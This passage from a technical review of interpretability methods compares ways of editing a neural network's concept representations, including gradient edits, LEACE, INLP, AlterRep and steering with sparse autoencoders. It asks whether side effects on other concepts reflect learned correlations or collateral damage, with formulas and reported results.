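ρ is a property of a particular trained network, and it can differ between networks that learned from the same records and predict them equally well.

The data seem to have determined the sign of ρ. An alignment of 0.5 is consistent with an angle of either 45 or 135 degrees, and at 135 degrees ρ would be about −0.7. If even one of the ten networks had that value, the standard deviation would have been around 0.4 or more, so all ten probably linked sun with warmth rather than with cold.

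Alignment is symmetric, so the penalty is the same whether rain affects temperature or temperature affects rain. Tucker and Shah present the experiment as teaching a network the right causal relationship between the two, but the penalty sets only how far one belief moves with the other. They had to choose that amount themselves, and they report no test on a cold, sunny day to show whether the choice affected how the networks handled new weather.

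### Similar ratios in later work

No later study appears to have used ρ itself, but some have used close relatives. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, propose a measure that is almost identical for small steps. If g is a readout's score for a concept and f is the model's output, it equals

(∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖²

A step of size ε along ∇g raises g by ε‖∇g‖² and f by ε(∇g · ∇f), so the ratio (∇g · ∇f)/‖∇g‖² is the change in f per unit change in g. If f and g are both beliefs and the target attribute has two values, this ratio is the small-step version of ρ. It also works on networks without prototypes, because g comes from retraining part of a copy of the model to predict the concept.

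The tests of ρ used classifiers of bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as bill shape and eye colour. For each photograph, the attributes were ranked by ρ. With one of the classifiers, the top 30 included 98% of the bird's actual attributes, compared with 73% for an older method that assumes each concept is a straight direction in z.

The plain product ∇g · ∇f also found 98%, so dividing by ‖∇g‖² made almost no difference. A version that changes one attribute while holding the other 111 fixed found only 31%. This test scores a method on finding the attributes a bird has. The classifier may not use all of them, so the test can't show which version best measures the classifier's use of attributes.

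In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a selectivity score for language models that is something like the inverse of ρ, in log-odds. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders, which split a model's inner vector into many component features. They then strengthened the feature most associated with one value, such as positive sentiment, and used probes at the last layer to measure the effect on every concept. The score divides the change in the intended value by the sum of the changes in the values of the other concepts.

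The average scores in two models ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects together usually outweighed the intended effect. Each sum of side effects covers seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect was very roughly 15 to 50% as large as the intended one.

Mueller and colleagues also varied the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, in the autoencoders' training data. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of six comparisons and reduced it in two. As in the weather experiment, a stronger correlation in the data did not reliably produce a stronger link, although here only the autoencoders were trained on the correlated data and the language models stayed fixed.

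Strengthening two features at once changed the log-odds by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The features did not interact, but each still changed several concepts. Perpendicular subspaces guarantee a ρ of 0 in a CSN, but in a language model even features in separate subspaces can affect the same concepts by the last layer, so researchers have to measure the effects there.

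## How the result depends on the way the edit is made

Different ways of editing the same attribute in the same network can give different values of ρ. Tucker and Shah added the plain gradient to z, the BERT experiments used the Adam optimiser, and Davies and colleagues used sign steps. These edits move z in different directions, and the effect on the observed attribute depends on the direction.

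### One formula for small edits

Let t be the log-odds of the target attribute and o the log-odds of the observed attribute, with gradients ∇t and ∇o with respect to z. When the target has two values, the gradient of its loss is parallel to ∇t, so a plain gradient edit moves z along ∇t. Other edits in effect multiply ∇t by a matrix M first, which stretches or turns it. A small step of size ε along M∇t changes the two log-odds by approximately

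change in t = ε (∇t·M∇t)

change in o = ε (∇o·M∇t)

Dividing the second by the first cancels ε:

log-odds ratio = (∇o·M∇t) / (∇t·M∇t)

The plain gradient corresponds to M = I, the identity matrix, which leaves ∇t unchanged. For two pairs of prototypes, the formula then gives cos θ × (D_obs/D_tar), as before.

Another choice is M = Σ, the covariance matrix of z across the dataset, which describes how much each number in z varies and how the numbers vary together. If both readouts are linear, ∇o·Σ∇t is the covariance of o and t across the data, and ∇t·Σ∇t is the variance of t. Their ratio is the slope of the regression line that predicts o from t. A researcher could calculate this slope from the unedited beliefs, so with linear readouts the covariance-weighted edit adds no information to an observed correlation.

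A sign step divides each entry of ∇t by its absolute value, leaving +1 or −1. Adam's first update is almost the same, because its running averages contain only one gradient at that point. Later updates also include earlier gradients, so they differ more from a sign step.

Two small examples show how much the choice of edit method matters. In both, z consists of two numbers, each with variance 1, and their correlation across the data is 0.8.

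| Target readout | Observed readout | Plain gradient | Covariance-weighted | Sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| (1, 0.2) | (−0.2, 1) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the plain gradient changes only the first number, which has no effect on the observed readout. The covariance-weighted step is (1, 0.8), because inputs with a higher first number usually have a higher second number too. In the second row, the readouts are perpendicular, so the plain gradient again gives 0. The sign step moves both numbers by 1, which raises t by 1.2 and o by 0.8.

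Side effects as large as 0.67 are less likely when z contains many numbers. If two perpendicular readouts each have 768 unrelated random weights, a sign step typically gives a ratio of about 0.03, positive or negative, because most of the side effects cancel. Real weights aren't random, though, and two readouts that rely heavily on the same few numbers can still produce a large ratio.

### What each edit keeps small

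For a fixed increase in t, the plain gradient step is the shortest in Euclidean distance, and the sign step keeps the largest change to any single number as small as possible. The covariance-weighted step is the shortest in Mahalanobis distance, which measures movement relative to how much the data vary in that direction.

In the first example, raising t by 2 from the average vector gives (2, 0) with the plain gradient edit and (2, 1.6) with the covariance-weighted edit. These vectors are at Mahalanobis distances of 3.3 and 2.0 from the average. The plain edit leaves the observed attribute unchanged but produces a vector in a region with few real inputs. The covariance-weighted edit produces a more typical vector, but only because it also changes the observed attribute. When two attributes are correlated in z, no edit can completely avoid both problems.

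The plain gradient also depends on the units in which a network stores z. Suppose the network in the second row of the table stored its first number at half the size, and both readouts doubled their weights for it. Every prediction would stay the same, but the readouts would become (2, 0.2) and (−0.4, 1), and the plain gradient's ratio would change from 0 to −0.15. The covariance-weighted ratio would not change, because Σ changes with the units.

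The choice of units for z matters less in Tucker and Shah's networks, where beliefs depend on ordinary distances in z. In most other networks, the next layer's weights can compensate for a change of units, so a plain gradient ratio of exactly 0 has no special meaning.

The result also depends on the probe, because the probe determines ∇t. On BERT, the dropout probes spread ∇t over more copies of the parse.

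### TCAV: using only the sign of the effect

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method by Been Kim and colleagues, uses only part of the formula. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) describes how TCAV would measure whether stripes matter to a classifier that recognises zebras. A user collects pictures of stripes and trains a linear classifier to separate their latent vectors from those of random pictures. The concept's direction v is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. For each zebra picture, the method calculates how fast the probability of "zebra" changes as z moves along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive rate, and the user compares it with scores for random concepts.

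The rate corresponds to the numerator of the log-odds formula, with v in place of M∇t. Keeping only its sign avoids the problem of saturated beliefs when there are two classes, because the factor p(1 − p) is always positive. But the score then ignores the size of the effect. If the line for age were at 89 degrees to the line for credit, the log-odds ratio would be only 0.017 with equal spacing, but every applicant's rate would be positive, so the score would be 1. At 91 degrees, the score would be 0. Janik and Sankaran found directions for which every example in a class had a positive rate, and used the standard deviation of the rates instead.

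### Removing an attribute: INLP and LEACE

Many experiments delete an attribute instead of changing its value. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the attribute, removes the part of z that lies along the classifier's weights, and repeats this on what remains. The repeated deletions in Jiang's experiments work in much the same way.

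Each removal is closely related to a gradient edit. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the loss ½t², which is smallest when the log-odds are 0. Its gradient is t∇t, and a step of size 1/‖∇t‖² gives

z' = z − (t/‖∇t‖²) ∇t

For a linear readout, this brings the log-odds to 0 and the belief to 0.5. The removal therefore has the same log-odds ratio as a plain gradient edit, and the two differ only in where they stop. *Shielded Representations* applies the same step to nonlinear classifiers, whose gradient varies with the input.

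*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which removes linear information in a single calculation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives its general formula. For an attribute with two values, the formula reduces to

z' = z − [w·(z − μ) / (w·Σw)] Σw

where μ is the average z and w contains the weights of a least-squares probe for the attribute. LEACE thus makes the covariance-weighted edit and stops when the probe's score reaches its average. The direction Σw is parallel to the line between the average vectors of the two groups.

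In the first example in the table, the least-squares probe for age uses only the first number. INLP's first round sets that number to 0, but the second number still carries some information about age because the two numbers are correlated. The next round sets the second number to 0 too, leaving nothing. LEACE instead produces (0, z₂ − 0.8z₁). The second number no longer correlates with age, but it keeps 36% of its original variance, which may include useful information about credit.

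Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) similarly report in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that INLP makes random changes to a model's vectors while it removes the target information. LEACE and Mean Projection, which deletes the direction between the group averages, are more targeted.

If the experimenter knows each input's label, *LEACE* has an even simpler version that uses the labels directly. For instance, if 80% of applicants are over 25, it takes the older group's average vector minus the younger group's, subtracts 20% of this difference from each older applicant's vector, and adds 80% of it to each younger applicant's. The two groups then have the same average.

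After LEACE, no linear classifier trained on the whole dataset can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores z. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that this guarantee need not hold within each value of the task label. Suppose older applicants score higher than younger ones along some direction among good credit risks, but lower among bad ones. The two gaps can cancel in the whole dataset, yet anyone who knows whether an applicant is a good or bad risk can still use the direction to guess the applicant's age.

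### AlterRep: reflection across a boundary

AlterRep, the linear method from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, uses INLP's classifiers to change an attribute's value. INLP supplies m perpendicular directions, each with a boundary between the two values. AlterRep splits z into a component along each direction and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. It keeps the remainder unchanged, flips the sign of each component that is on the wrong side of its boundary for the target value, and multiplies all m components by a strength α.

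The original experiments used eight directions and α = 4, so a component of −0.5 on the wrong side of a boundary becomes +2. A component of −0.01 becomes only +0.04, so a vector that starts near a boundary stays near it. With one direction and a linear observed readout, the log-odds ratio is again the same as for a plain gradient edit, but with several directions it also depends on how far z lies from each boundary.

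The experiments tested whether BERT uses information about where a relative clause ends when it predicts a verb. In "The skater the officers love … happy", the missing verb should agree with "skater". If BERT uses this information, an edit that makes it represent the verb as part of the clause should make agreement with "officers" more likely. Edits in the middle layers had this effect, although linear classifiers could find the clause boundary in every layer. In the 12-layer BERT, directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types.

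### Long steps and curved readouts

The log-odds formula is exact for linear readouts at any step length. If a readout is curved, its gradient changes as z moves, so the ratio can depend on the step's length and direction. Suppose t = z₁ and o = z₂ + z₁². At z = (0, 0), the formula gives a ratio of 0. A step of 0.1 along z₁ gives 0.1, a step of 1 gives 1, and a step of −1 gives −1.

When the readout is nonlinear, a single gradient step can end at a different point from many short ones, as with FGSM, which takes one step, and PGD, which takes several. Two papers can therefore use the same loss and reach the same target belief but report different ratios.

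*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence from activation patching that edits are harder to interpret when they move the activations further. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching estimates include interactions between the replaced parts, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

The small-step approximation holds further in some models than in others. Shafran and Geva tested it at 14 edit strengths, from 0.3 to 128, and found that it closely predicted the overall size of the change in a language model's output. But edits strong enough to bring out unlikely words also make the text less fluent. At a fluency score of 0.8 out of 1, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words already among the model's top 2.5%. In Llama and Mistral, substantial amounts went to other words only at strengths of 10 or more, where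 fluency had fallen below 0.6.

### Vectors the network would never produce

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined how often edited vectors fall outside the range of unedited ones. Suppose the unedited vectors for a class fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

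They then compared real and edited vectors for three methods that researchers use on language models: adding the difference between two group averages, reconstructing a vector with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping learned subspaces between inputs. All three shifted the distribution of vectors by more than sampling variation would. None of them is a gradient edit, but the first resembles moving z along a linear probe's weights, because both add a fixed direction to every vector.

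An edit that moves the representation outside its normal range is harmless if the change doesn't affect the later layers. Grant and colleagues use a small artificial network to show how such an edit can mislead. The network has three units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive. It predicts class A if the sum of the outputs is positive. Real class A vectors activate the first or second unit, but never the third.

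Adding the difference between the class averages to two class B vectors makes the network choose A both times. For one of them, only the third unit is active after the edit, and that unit plays no part in recognising real class A vectors. Anyone who looked only at the output would wrongly think the edit had reproduced the way the network recognises A. The other edit is less worrying because it works through the first unit.

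Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited vector to the nearest point between real vectors of the desired class. If the effect disappears, they take this to confirm that the edit worked through an unnatural pathway. However, a point halfway between two normal vectors may itself be abnormal, and in their own example the test also rejects the good edit. Both edited vectors move to the midpoint of the two real class A vectors, where the network's score is exactly 0, so the network no longer chooses A.

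An edit can also do damage that shows up only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate number v represents the context. The network assigns the edited vector to class A when v is below 0.75 and to a third class, C, when v is above 0.75. According to the published weights, it would assign the unedited vector to C only when v was above 1.25. A test with v = 0.5 would miss this damage.

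To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues trained the subspace swaps with an extra penalty on the difference between each edited vector and the average of real vectors that have the values the edit was meant to produce. On a Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the edited vectors closer to normal ones without making the swaps less accurate. In artificial data, the penalty reduced the distance between the distributions of edited and real vectors from 0.032 to 0.007, and the swaps transferred better to new classes. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that the penalty reduces departures from the normal range without targeting the harmful ones.

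A gradient edit could include a similar penalty, provided the dataset has examples of the required combination. Changing the weather from hot to cold while keeping it sunny would require the average vector of cold, sunny days, but Tucker and Shah's artificial world had no such days.

A simpler precaution is to measure how unusual the edited vector is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score a language model's answers, calculates the Mahalanobis distance of each edited activation and flags any above 2. The printed threshold is too low for long vectors, because typical distances grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. An ordinary vector with 768 numbers would be about 28 from the average. It is safer to compare the edited vector's distance with those of real vectors that were not used to estimate the average and covariance.

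The library labels a flagged edit harmless if it changes the output by less than a tenth of the difference between the outputs for the two original inputs, and "pernicious" otherwise. But a successful edit should also have a large effect, so an edit labeled "pernicious" could have produced either a misleading result or a real one from an unusual vector.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

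Canby and colleagues give formulas for completeness and selectivity. They judge an edit with separate probes, called "oracle probes" in the 2024 version of their paper and "validation probes" in the 2025 version.

Completeness compares a validation probe's belief after the edit with the intended belief:

completeness = 1 − δ(belief after the edit, intended belief)

Here δ is the total variation distance, which for two values is the difference between the probabilities. If the edit targets "over 25" and the validation probe then gives that value a probability of 0.95, completeness is 0.95.

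For methods that remove an attribute, the intended belief assigns equal probability to each of the attribute's k values. This makes the greatest possible distance smaller, so the formula multiplies δ by k/(k − 1) so that the score still ranges from 0 to 1.

Selectivity compares the beliefs about another attribute before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − δ(belief after, belief before) / m

where m is the largest change possible from the starting belief. If the belief in good credit falls from 0.8 to 0.6, δ is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

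reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

In this example it is 0.84. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so an edit that does almost nothing scores poorly even if it is perfectly selective.

Here a change in the credit belief is treated as a flaw in the edit, whereas ρ is meant to measure that change. The difference lies partly in which probes measure the beliefs. Canby and colleagues trained their validation probes on data in which the two attributes were independent, so that relying on one attribute would not help a probe predict the other. They trained the probes that guided the edits on data that kept the correlation, as most researchers would have to do in practice.

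### What the comparison found

The task was subject-verb agreement, as in "the boy with the keys … the door", where the verb should be "locks". The target attribute was the subject's grammatical number, and the other attribute was that of the noun just before the gap, here "keys". The researchers used more than a million Wikipedia sentences, with separate portions for training the two kinds of probes and for testing. In the last layer, the validation probes were 97.3% accurate for the subject and 94.4% for the other noun.

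The experiments covered six methods. INLP and RLACE remove linear information, with RLACE searching for the smallest subspace whose removal defeats a linear classifier. AlterRep makes linear changes. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, use the loss of a nonlinear probe to choose an edit inside a box around the representation z. The table gives the reliability of each method in the last layer, at its best setting. Only three methods were run on the two larger Pythia language models, to save computing time.

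| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

In the 2024 version, AlterRep ranked first, with a reliability of 0.83 against 0.55 for FGSM. The 2025 version keeps those scores as the results for BERT, where AlterRep led only in the last three of the 12 layers. On the other four models, the gradient-based edits scored between 0.92 and 0.98 and beat every linear method. Canby and colleagues now conclude that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones.

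Nonlinear validation probes might favour edits that also use nonlinear probes, so the researchers repeated the comparison on BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, although AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers was smaller. The researchers suggest that middle layers may encode attributes nonlinearly, while the last layer must make them easy to separate linearly. This doesn't explain why INLP and AlterRep became much less reliable in GPT-2's last layer.

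The scores for the removal methods may be too low. About 70% of the subjects were singular, and a validation probe might predict singular with about 70% probability when a vector contains no information about number. Even a perfect removal would then have a completeness of only 0.6, and its reliability could not exceed 0.75. Canby and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect this behavior, since the probes were not trained on edited vectors. INLP's score of 0.841 on Pythia-1.4B is above both limits, so the probes didn't always behave this way.

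The grammatical numbers of the subject and the other noun were also only weakly correlated (about 0.17, calculated from the published counts for the test sentences). High selectivity on this task therefore doesn't guarantee high selectivity for more strongly correlated attributes.

The comparison also doesn't show what makes the gradient-based edits better, because they differ from AlterRep in the type of probe, the direction of the step and the limit on its size. Testing whether the nonlinear probe is responsible would require running FGSM with a linear probe as well. The comparison also leaves out the edit that defines ρ, a single plain gradient step without a box.

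Within each method, stronger settings generally made the edits more complete but less selective. The gradient-based edits changed the models' choice of verb most at settings stronger than the most reliable one, where they were almost perfectly complete but had larger side effects. A researcher who chose the setting with the greatest effect on the output would therefore choose an edit that also disturbs other attributes. Researchers can instead use validation probes to choose the setting before looking at the output.

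### Why the same edit affects inputs differently

With linear readouts, the same small edit gives the same log-odds ratio for every input. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so ∇o can change from one input to the next.

Shafran and Geva used the three factors in their formula, capacity, responsiveness and alignment, to measure how the effect of an edit varies. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%. Low alignment could reverse it, so that editing along a direction associated with a concept made the concept less likely.

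Capacity was concentrated in a small part of z. In a typical context, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the total. Those directions also changed with the context. For each concept, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would promote it most in a given sentence, then compared these directions across sentences. In early layers, the directions were almost perpendicular. In later layers they became more similar, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. When a direction from one sentence was used in another, it achieved at most 40% of the alignment of that sentence's own best direction.

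The position of an edit in the text can matter as much as its direction. In one example, the researchers moved the vectors for "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" along a direction for green and calculated the effect on the probability that the next word would be "green". The last word had the highest capacity, but the edit's alignment there was only 0.14. At the earlier word "green", the alignment was 0.88 and the effect was 3.2 times as large as at the last word.

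These results suggest another choice of M, a matrix that keeps only the part of a step in the high-capacity directions. Shafran and Geva apply this idea while training the probe by restricting its weights to 128 such directions. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma, while the probes' accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for the variation. The difference between a language model's vectors for the same request with and without a concept is the ideal edit for that input, and the paper treats it as the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector averaged over many inputs usually has one component along this axis and another perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component can help or hinder the concept, depending on its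 direction.

The size of the sideways part is easy to calculate given the axis, but its effect is harder to predict. The axis is the sum of changes in many overlapping concepts, and different combinations can have the same sum. In two dimensions, for example, the axis (1, 1) could be one unit of a concept along (1, 0) plus one unit of another along (0, 1), or 1.41 units of a third concept along the diagonal. The same sideways push could therefore promote the target concept in one input and suppress it in another, even though the two inputs have the same axis.

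Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B with 100 concepts. Shrinking the sideways part made a concept appear only at higher steering strengths, but kept the text coherent for longer. This result supports the claim that the sideways part matters.

They also checked whether inputs with similar axes needed similar steering strengths before the concept appeared. The correlation was not statistically significant (−0.034). The hypothesis predicts this result, but a simpler explanation would too. The strength needed also depends on how likely the concept was before the edit, and two inputs with similar axes can start from very different probabilities. Comparing only inputs with similar starting probabilities would help separate the two explanations.

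## When a measured effect is evidence of a learned correlation

Suppose an edit to age changes a network's belief about credit risk, and the change persists across different step sizes and edit methods. Several mechanisms inside the network could produce this result, and not all of them mean that the credit prediction relies on age.

### A shared direction or a path between attributes

In Tucker and Shah's networks, the age and credit readouts both take the latent representation z as input, and neither feeds into the other. The belief about age therefore doesn't cause the belief about credit, and an edit to age can change the credit belief only through a direction in z that the two readouts share.

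In a language model, the layers after the edit may also compute one attribute from the other. Suppose a researcher edits z at layer 10 and reads credit at layer 20. At layer 10, z has two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The log-odds of "over 25" are z₁, and a probe gives the log-odds of good credit as z₂ + 0.5z₁. The later layers carry this second value forward and add 0.3z₁ because they also use age, so the credit log-odds at layer 20 are z₂ + 0.8z₁.

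Raising z₁ by 1 raises the final credit log-odds by 0.8. Of this, 0.5 comes from the shared direction and 0.3 from the later computation, but the reading at layer 20 can't separate them. A second edit can, if it raises the age score while holding the early credit score fixed:

| Change to z at layer 10 | Age, layer 10 | Credit, layer 10 | Credit, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
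| (1, −0.5) | +1 | 0 | +0.3 |

To find the second edit in general, take the age gradient ∇t and subtract the part that lies along the credit gradient ∇o:

step = ∇t − [(∇t·∇o) / (∇o·∇o)] ∇o

A similar experiment tests whether an effect passes through a third attribute. A model might infer years of employment from age, and credit from years of employment. The researcher edits age at an early layer, lets the model compute years of employment, resets that attribute to its unedited value and reads credit at the end. If the reset removes the change in credit, the effect passed through years of employment.

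Statisticians call this mediation analysis. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a version that splits a total effect into a direct effect, one indirect effect for each intermediate attribute, and a remainder for interactions between them. They note that Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis in 2020 to study bias in language models. The intermediate variables in that work were single neurons and attention heads, which move information between words.

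A reset works only if it covers every copy of the intermediate attribute. If the probe misses a copy, the effect still passes through that copy and looks direct.

Later layers can also undo an edit. *Stories in Space* reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B along a probe's weights at one layer was ineffective, and attributes this to later layers correcting the change. Steering across seven layers worked, as did a single-layer edit along the difference between two group averages. A small effect at the end of a model therefore doesn't rule out a strong link at the edited layer. Editing seven layers at once overcomes the correction, but makes it harder to find where one attribute begins to affect the other.

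### Learned dependence or collateral damage

When an edit to age changes the credit belief, ρ measures the change as learned dependence, while selectivity measures it as an unintended side effect of the edit. The first interpretation assumes that the edit changed only the network's representation of age, and the second assumes that a clean edit would not have changed the credit belief.

The argument for calling the effect damage starts from what it means to represent two concepts separately. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) bases its tests on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that thoughts are built from reusable parts. On this view, removing "John" from "John loves Mary" should leave an empty slot and keep the rest intact. The paper's modularity test deletes one concept from a network's representation and requires that probes still find the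 others.

The test used artificial images that combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines. Each of the 18 combinations had 1,000 training images, so shape gave no information about layout. If deleting "horizontal" had also deleted "oval", a correlation in the images could not have explained it. Deleting one concept did not delete the others in these networks, so it is sometimes possible to edit one concept without disturbing others.

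Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to tell whether an edit to a representation has changed only the intended attribute.

The argument for calling the effect dependence is that some attributes should change together. If an edit makes a language model represent Tokyo as a French city, the model should also place Tokyo in Europe. An edit that changed the country but left the continent as Asia would be more selective, but a worse counterfactual.

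Sakata, Ito and colleagues built a test on this idea in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026). They derived a direction for each category, such as "part of Japan", then subtracted the original country's direction from a place's vector and added a new country's. They asked the model separately about the place's country, region and continent. Moving Tokyo to France should change all three answers, while moving it to China should change only the country. The table gives the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, where a change counts as a success if the new answer scores above the original.

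| New country | Country changes | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same region | 0.42 | 0.85 (should stay) | 0.85 (should stay) |
| Same continent, new region | 0.32 | 0.55 (should change) | 0.85 (should stay) |
| New continent | 0.30 | 0.56 (should change) | 0.63 (should change) |

The continent changed in 63% of the cases where it should have and stayed the same in 85% of the cases where it should have. We wouldn't expect random damage to follow geography, so these side effects seem to reflect a correlation the model learned.

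In the last row, the continent changed about twice as often as the country. If both rates cover the same places, at least a third of those places switched continent without switching country. That is hard to explain if the model works out the continent from the country it predicts, and easier if the direction for "part of France" already contains a direction for Europe. Sakata and colleagues say their results don't establish step-by-step propagation. They also edited every layer at once, so the experiment doesn't show where the change in continent began.

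Two of their comparisons are useful as controls. Replacing the edit with a random direction of the same length reduced the success rate for changing a direct category from 0.56 to 0.0014, averaged over five subject areas, so the size of the edit alone does not explain the effect. A simpler method, whose direction was the average vector of the places in each country, preserved the region and continent best (0.86 to 0.87) but was the worst at changing answers (0.12 to 0.35). If the test had included only cases that should stay the same, this weak edit would have looked the most precise.

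The random-direction control checks only whether a random push produces the intended new answer. Random pushes could disturb many other attributes even if they almost never produce that answer. A researcher studying side effects therefore also has to record the observed attribute after the random push.

Age and credit have no map that determines how far one belief should move with the other. Separately trained probes can still help to tell dependence from damage. Suppose z contains a number a that carries information about age and a number c that carries information about credit history. Consider two networks:

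| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "over 25" | a | a + 0.5c |
| Log-odds of good credit | c + 0.5a | c |
| Cosine between the two readouts | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gradient edit to age that raises a by 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Resulting change in credit log-odds | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Network A treats being older as evidence of good credit. Network B treats good credit as evidence of being older, and its credit prediction does not depend on age. Both have learned an association, but only network A would worry a fairness auditor. The angle between the readouts and the change in the credit log-odds are the same in both networks.

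We can train a new credit probe on applicants among whom age and credit are independent. The number a doesn't help this probe, so it uses only c. After the edit, its output doesn't change in network A but changes by 0.5 in network B. If the network's credit belief changes but the new probe's output doesn't, the network is using age as evidence about credit. If both change, the edit has altered the credit information itself, which is what selectivity is meant to detect. This test fails if z stores both kinds of information in a single number, because then no probe can separate them.

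### Matrices of effects between concepts

With more than two attributes, researchers can edit each one in turn and record the effect on all the others. Mueller and colleagues did this for the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B by steering sparse autoencoder features.

The autoencoder's encoder turns the model's inner vector into a list of features, and the decoder learns to rebuild the vector from them. Training pushes most features to zero for any given input, which is meant to make each feature stand for one recognisable concept, such as the past tense.

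The study's grammar produced 382,459 training sentences. Each had a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a subject area (news, science, fantasy or other), for 11 values in all. For each value, the researchers found the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its highest activity in the training data. They then decoded the features and added back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error, so that only the steering changed the model's vector.

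The researchers used probes at the last layer to measure the changes in log-odds, and put them in a matrix with a row for each steered value and a column for each measured value. If the concepts were independent, the entries on the diagonal would be large and positive, entries for two different values of the same concept, such as news and science, would be negative, and the rest would be close to zero.

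Steering each concept changed that concept as expected, but it also changed many unrelated ones. This was not apparent from standard measures of the features. Most features helped to predict only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over about ten features. Strengthening a feature that responds to a single concept can still affect several concepts.

The researchers summarised each row with the selectivity score and each column with a matching independence score. Independence is the effect of a value's own feature on that value, divided by the total effect of the features for other concepts. The table gives the average scores at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 between science and positive sentiment in the autoencoders' training sentences.

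| Autoencoder | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the basic design) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Top-K (keeps only the most active features) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| SSAE (learns from differences between sentences) | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Independence fell in four of the six comparisons and rose in two. Mueller and colleagues describe the pattern of side effects as qualitatively similar even at a correlation of 0.9.

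Such a matrix is not a reliable record of the correlations in those sentences, because the side effects were already there when the correlation was 0.1 and stayed largely the same when it was much stronger. But only the autoencoders learned from the correlated sentences, so the experiment doesn't rule out that language models learn correlations from their own training data. Some side effects may reflect the far larger collections of text that the language models learned from, where scientific writing may well use the passive more often than fantasy does. Testing this would require training language models on text with known correlations.

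The SSAEs worked on the last layer, where the probes also read the concepts, so no later layers could compute one concept from another. Their average selectivity, 0.29 to 0.50, was still within the range of the autoencoders that worked on a middle layer. Shared directions can therefore produce side effects of this size without a path from one concept to another.

A matrix that records correlations should have a kind of symmetry, because the correlation between science and positive sentiment is the same in both directions. The researcher can check this by dividing each row by its diagonal entry, which turns the entries into ratios of changes in log-odds, and then multiplying the entry for science's effect on positive sentiment by the entry for the reverse effect. With linear readouts, the product is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients if the edits follow the plain gradient,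 or the squared correlation between the two log-odds if the edits are covariance-weighted. The researcher can compare either number with the squared correlation between the labels in the training data.

This check should leave out pairs of values from the same concept, such as news and science. The probe's probabilities for those values add up to a fixed total, so an edit that raises the probability of news will tend to lower that of science in any network.

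*Stories in Space* offers better evidence that side effects follow something the model learned. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate stories from 0 to 10 for each of six emotions. Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. They also mapped the emotions using the model's ratings without steering, and the map resembled one based on human ratings of emotion words. Steering had more similar effects on emotions that were closer together on the model's map (r = 0.65). For a set of story genres, the correlation was 0.42.

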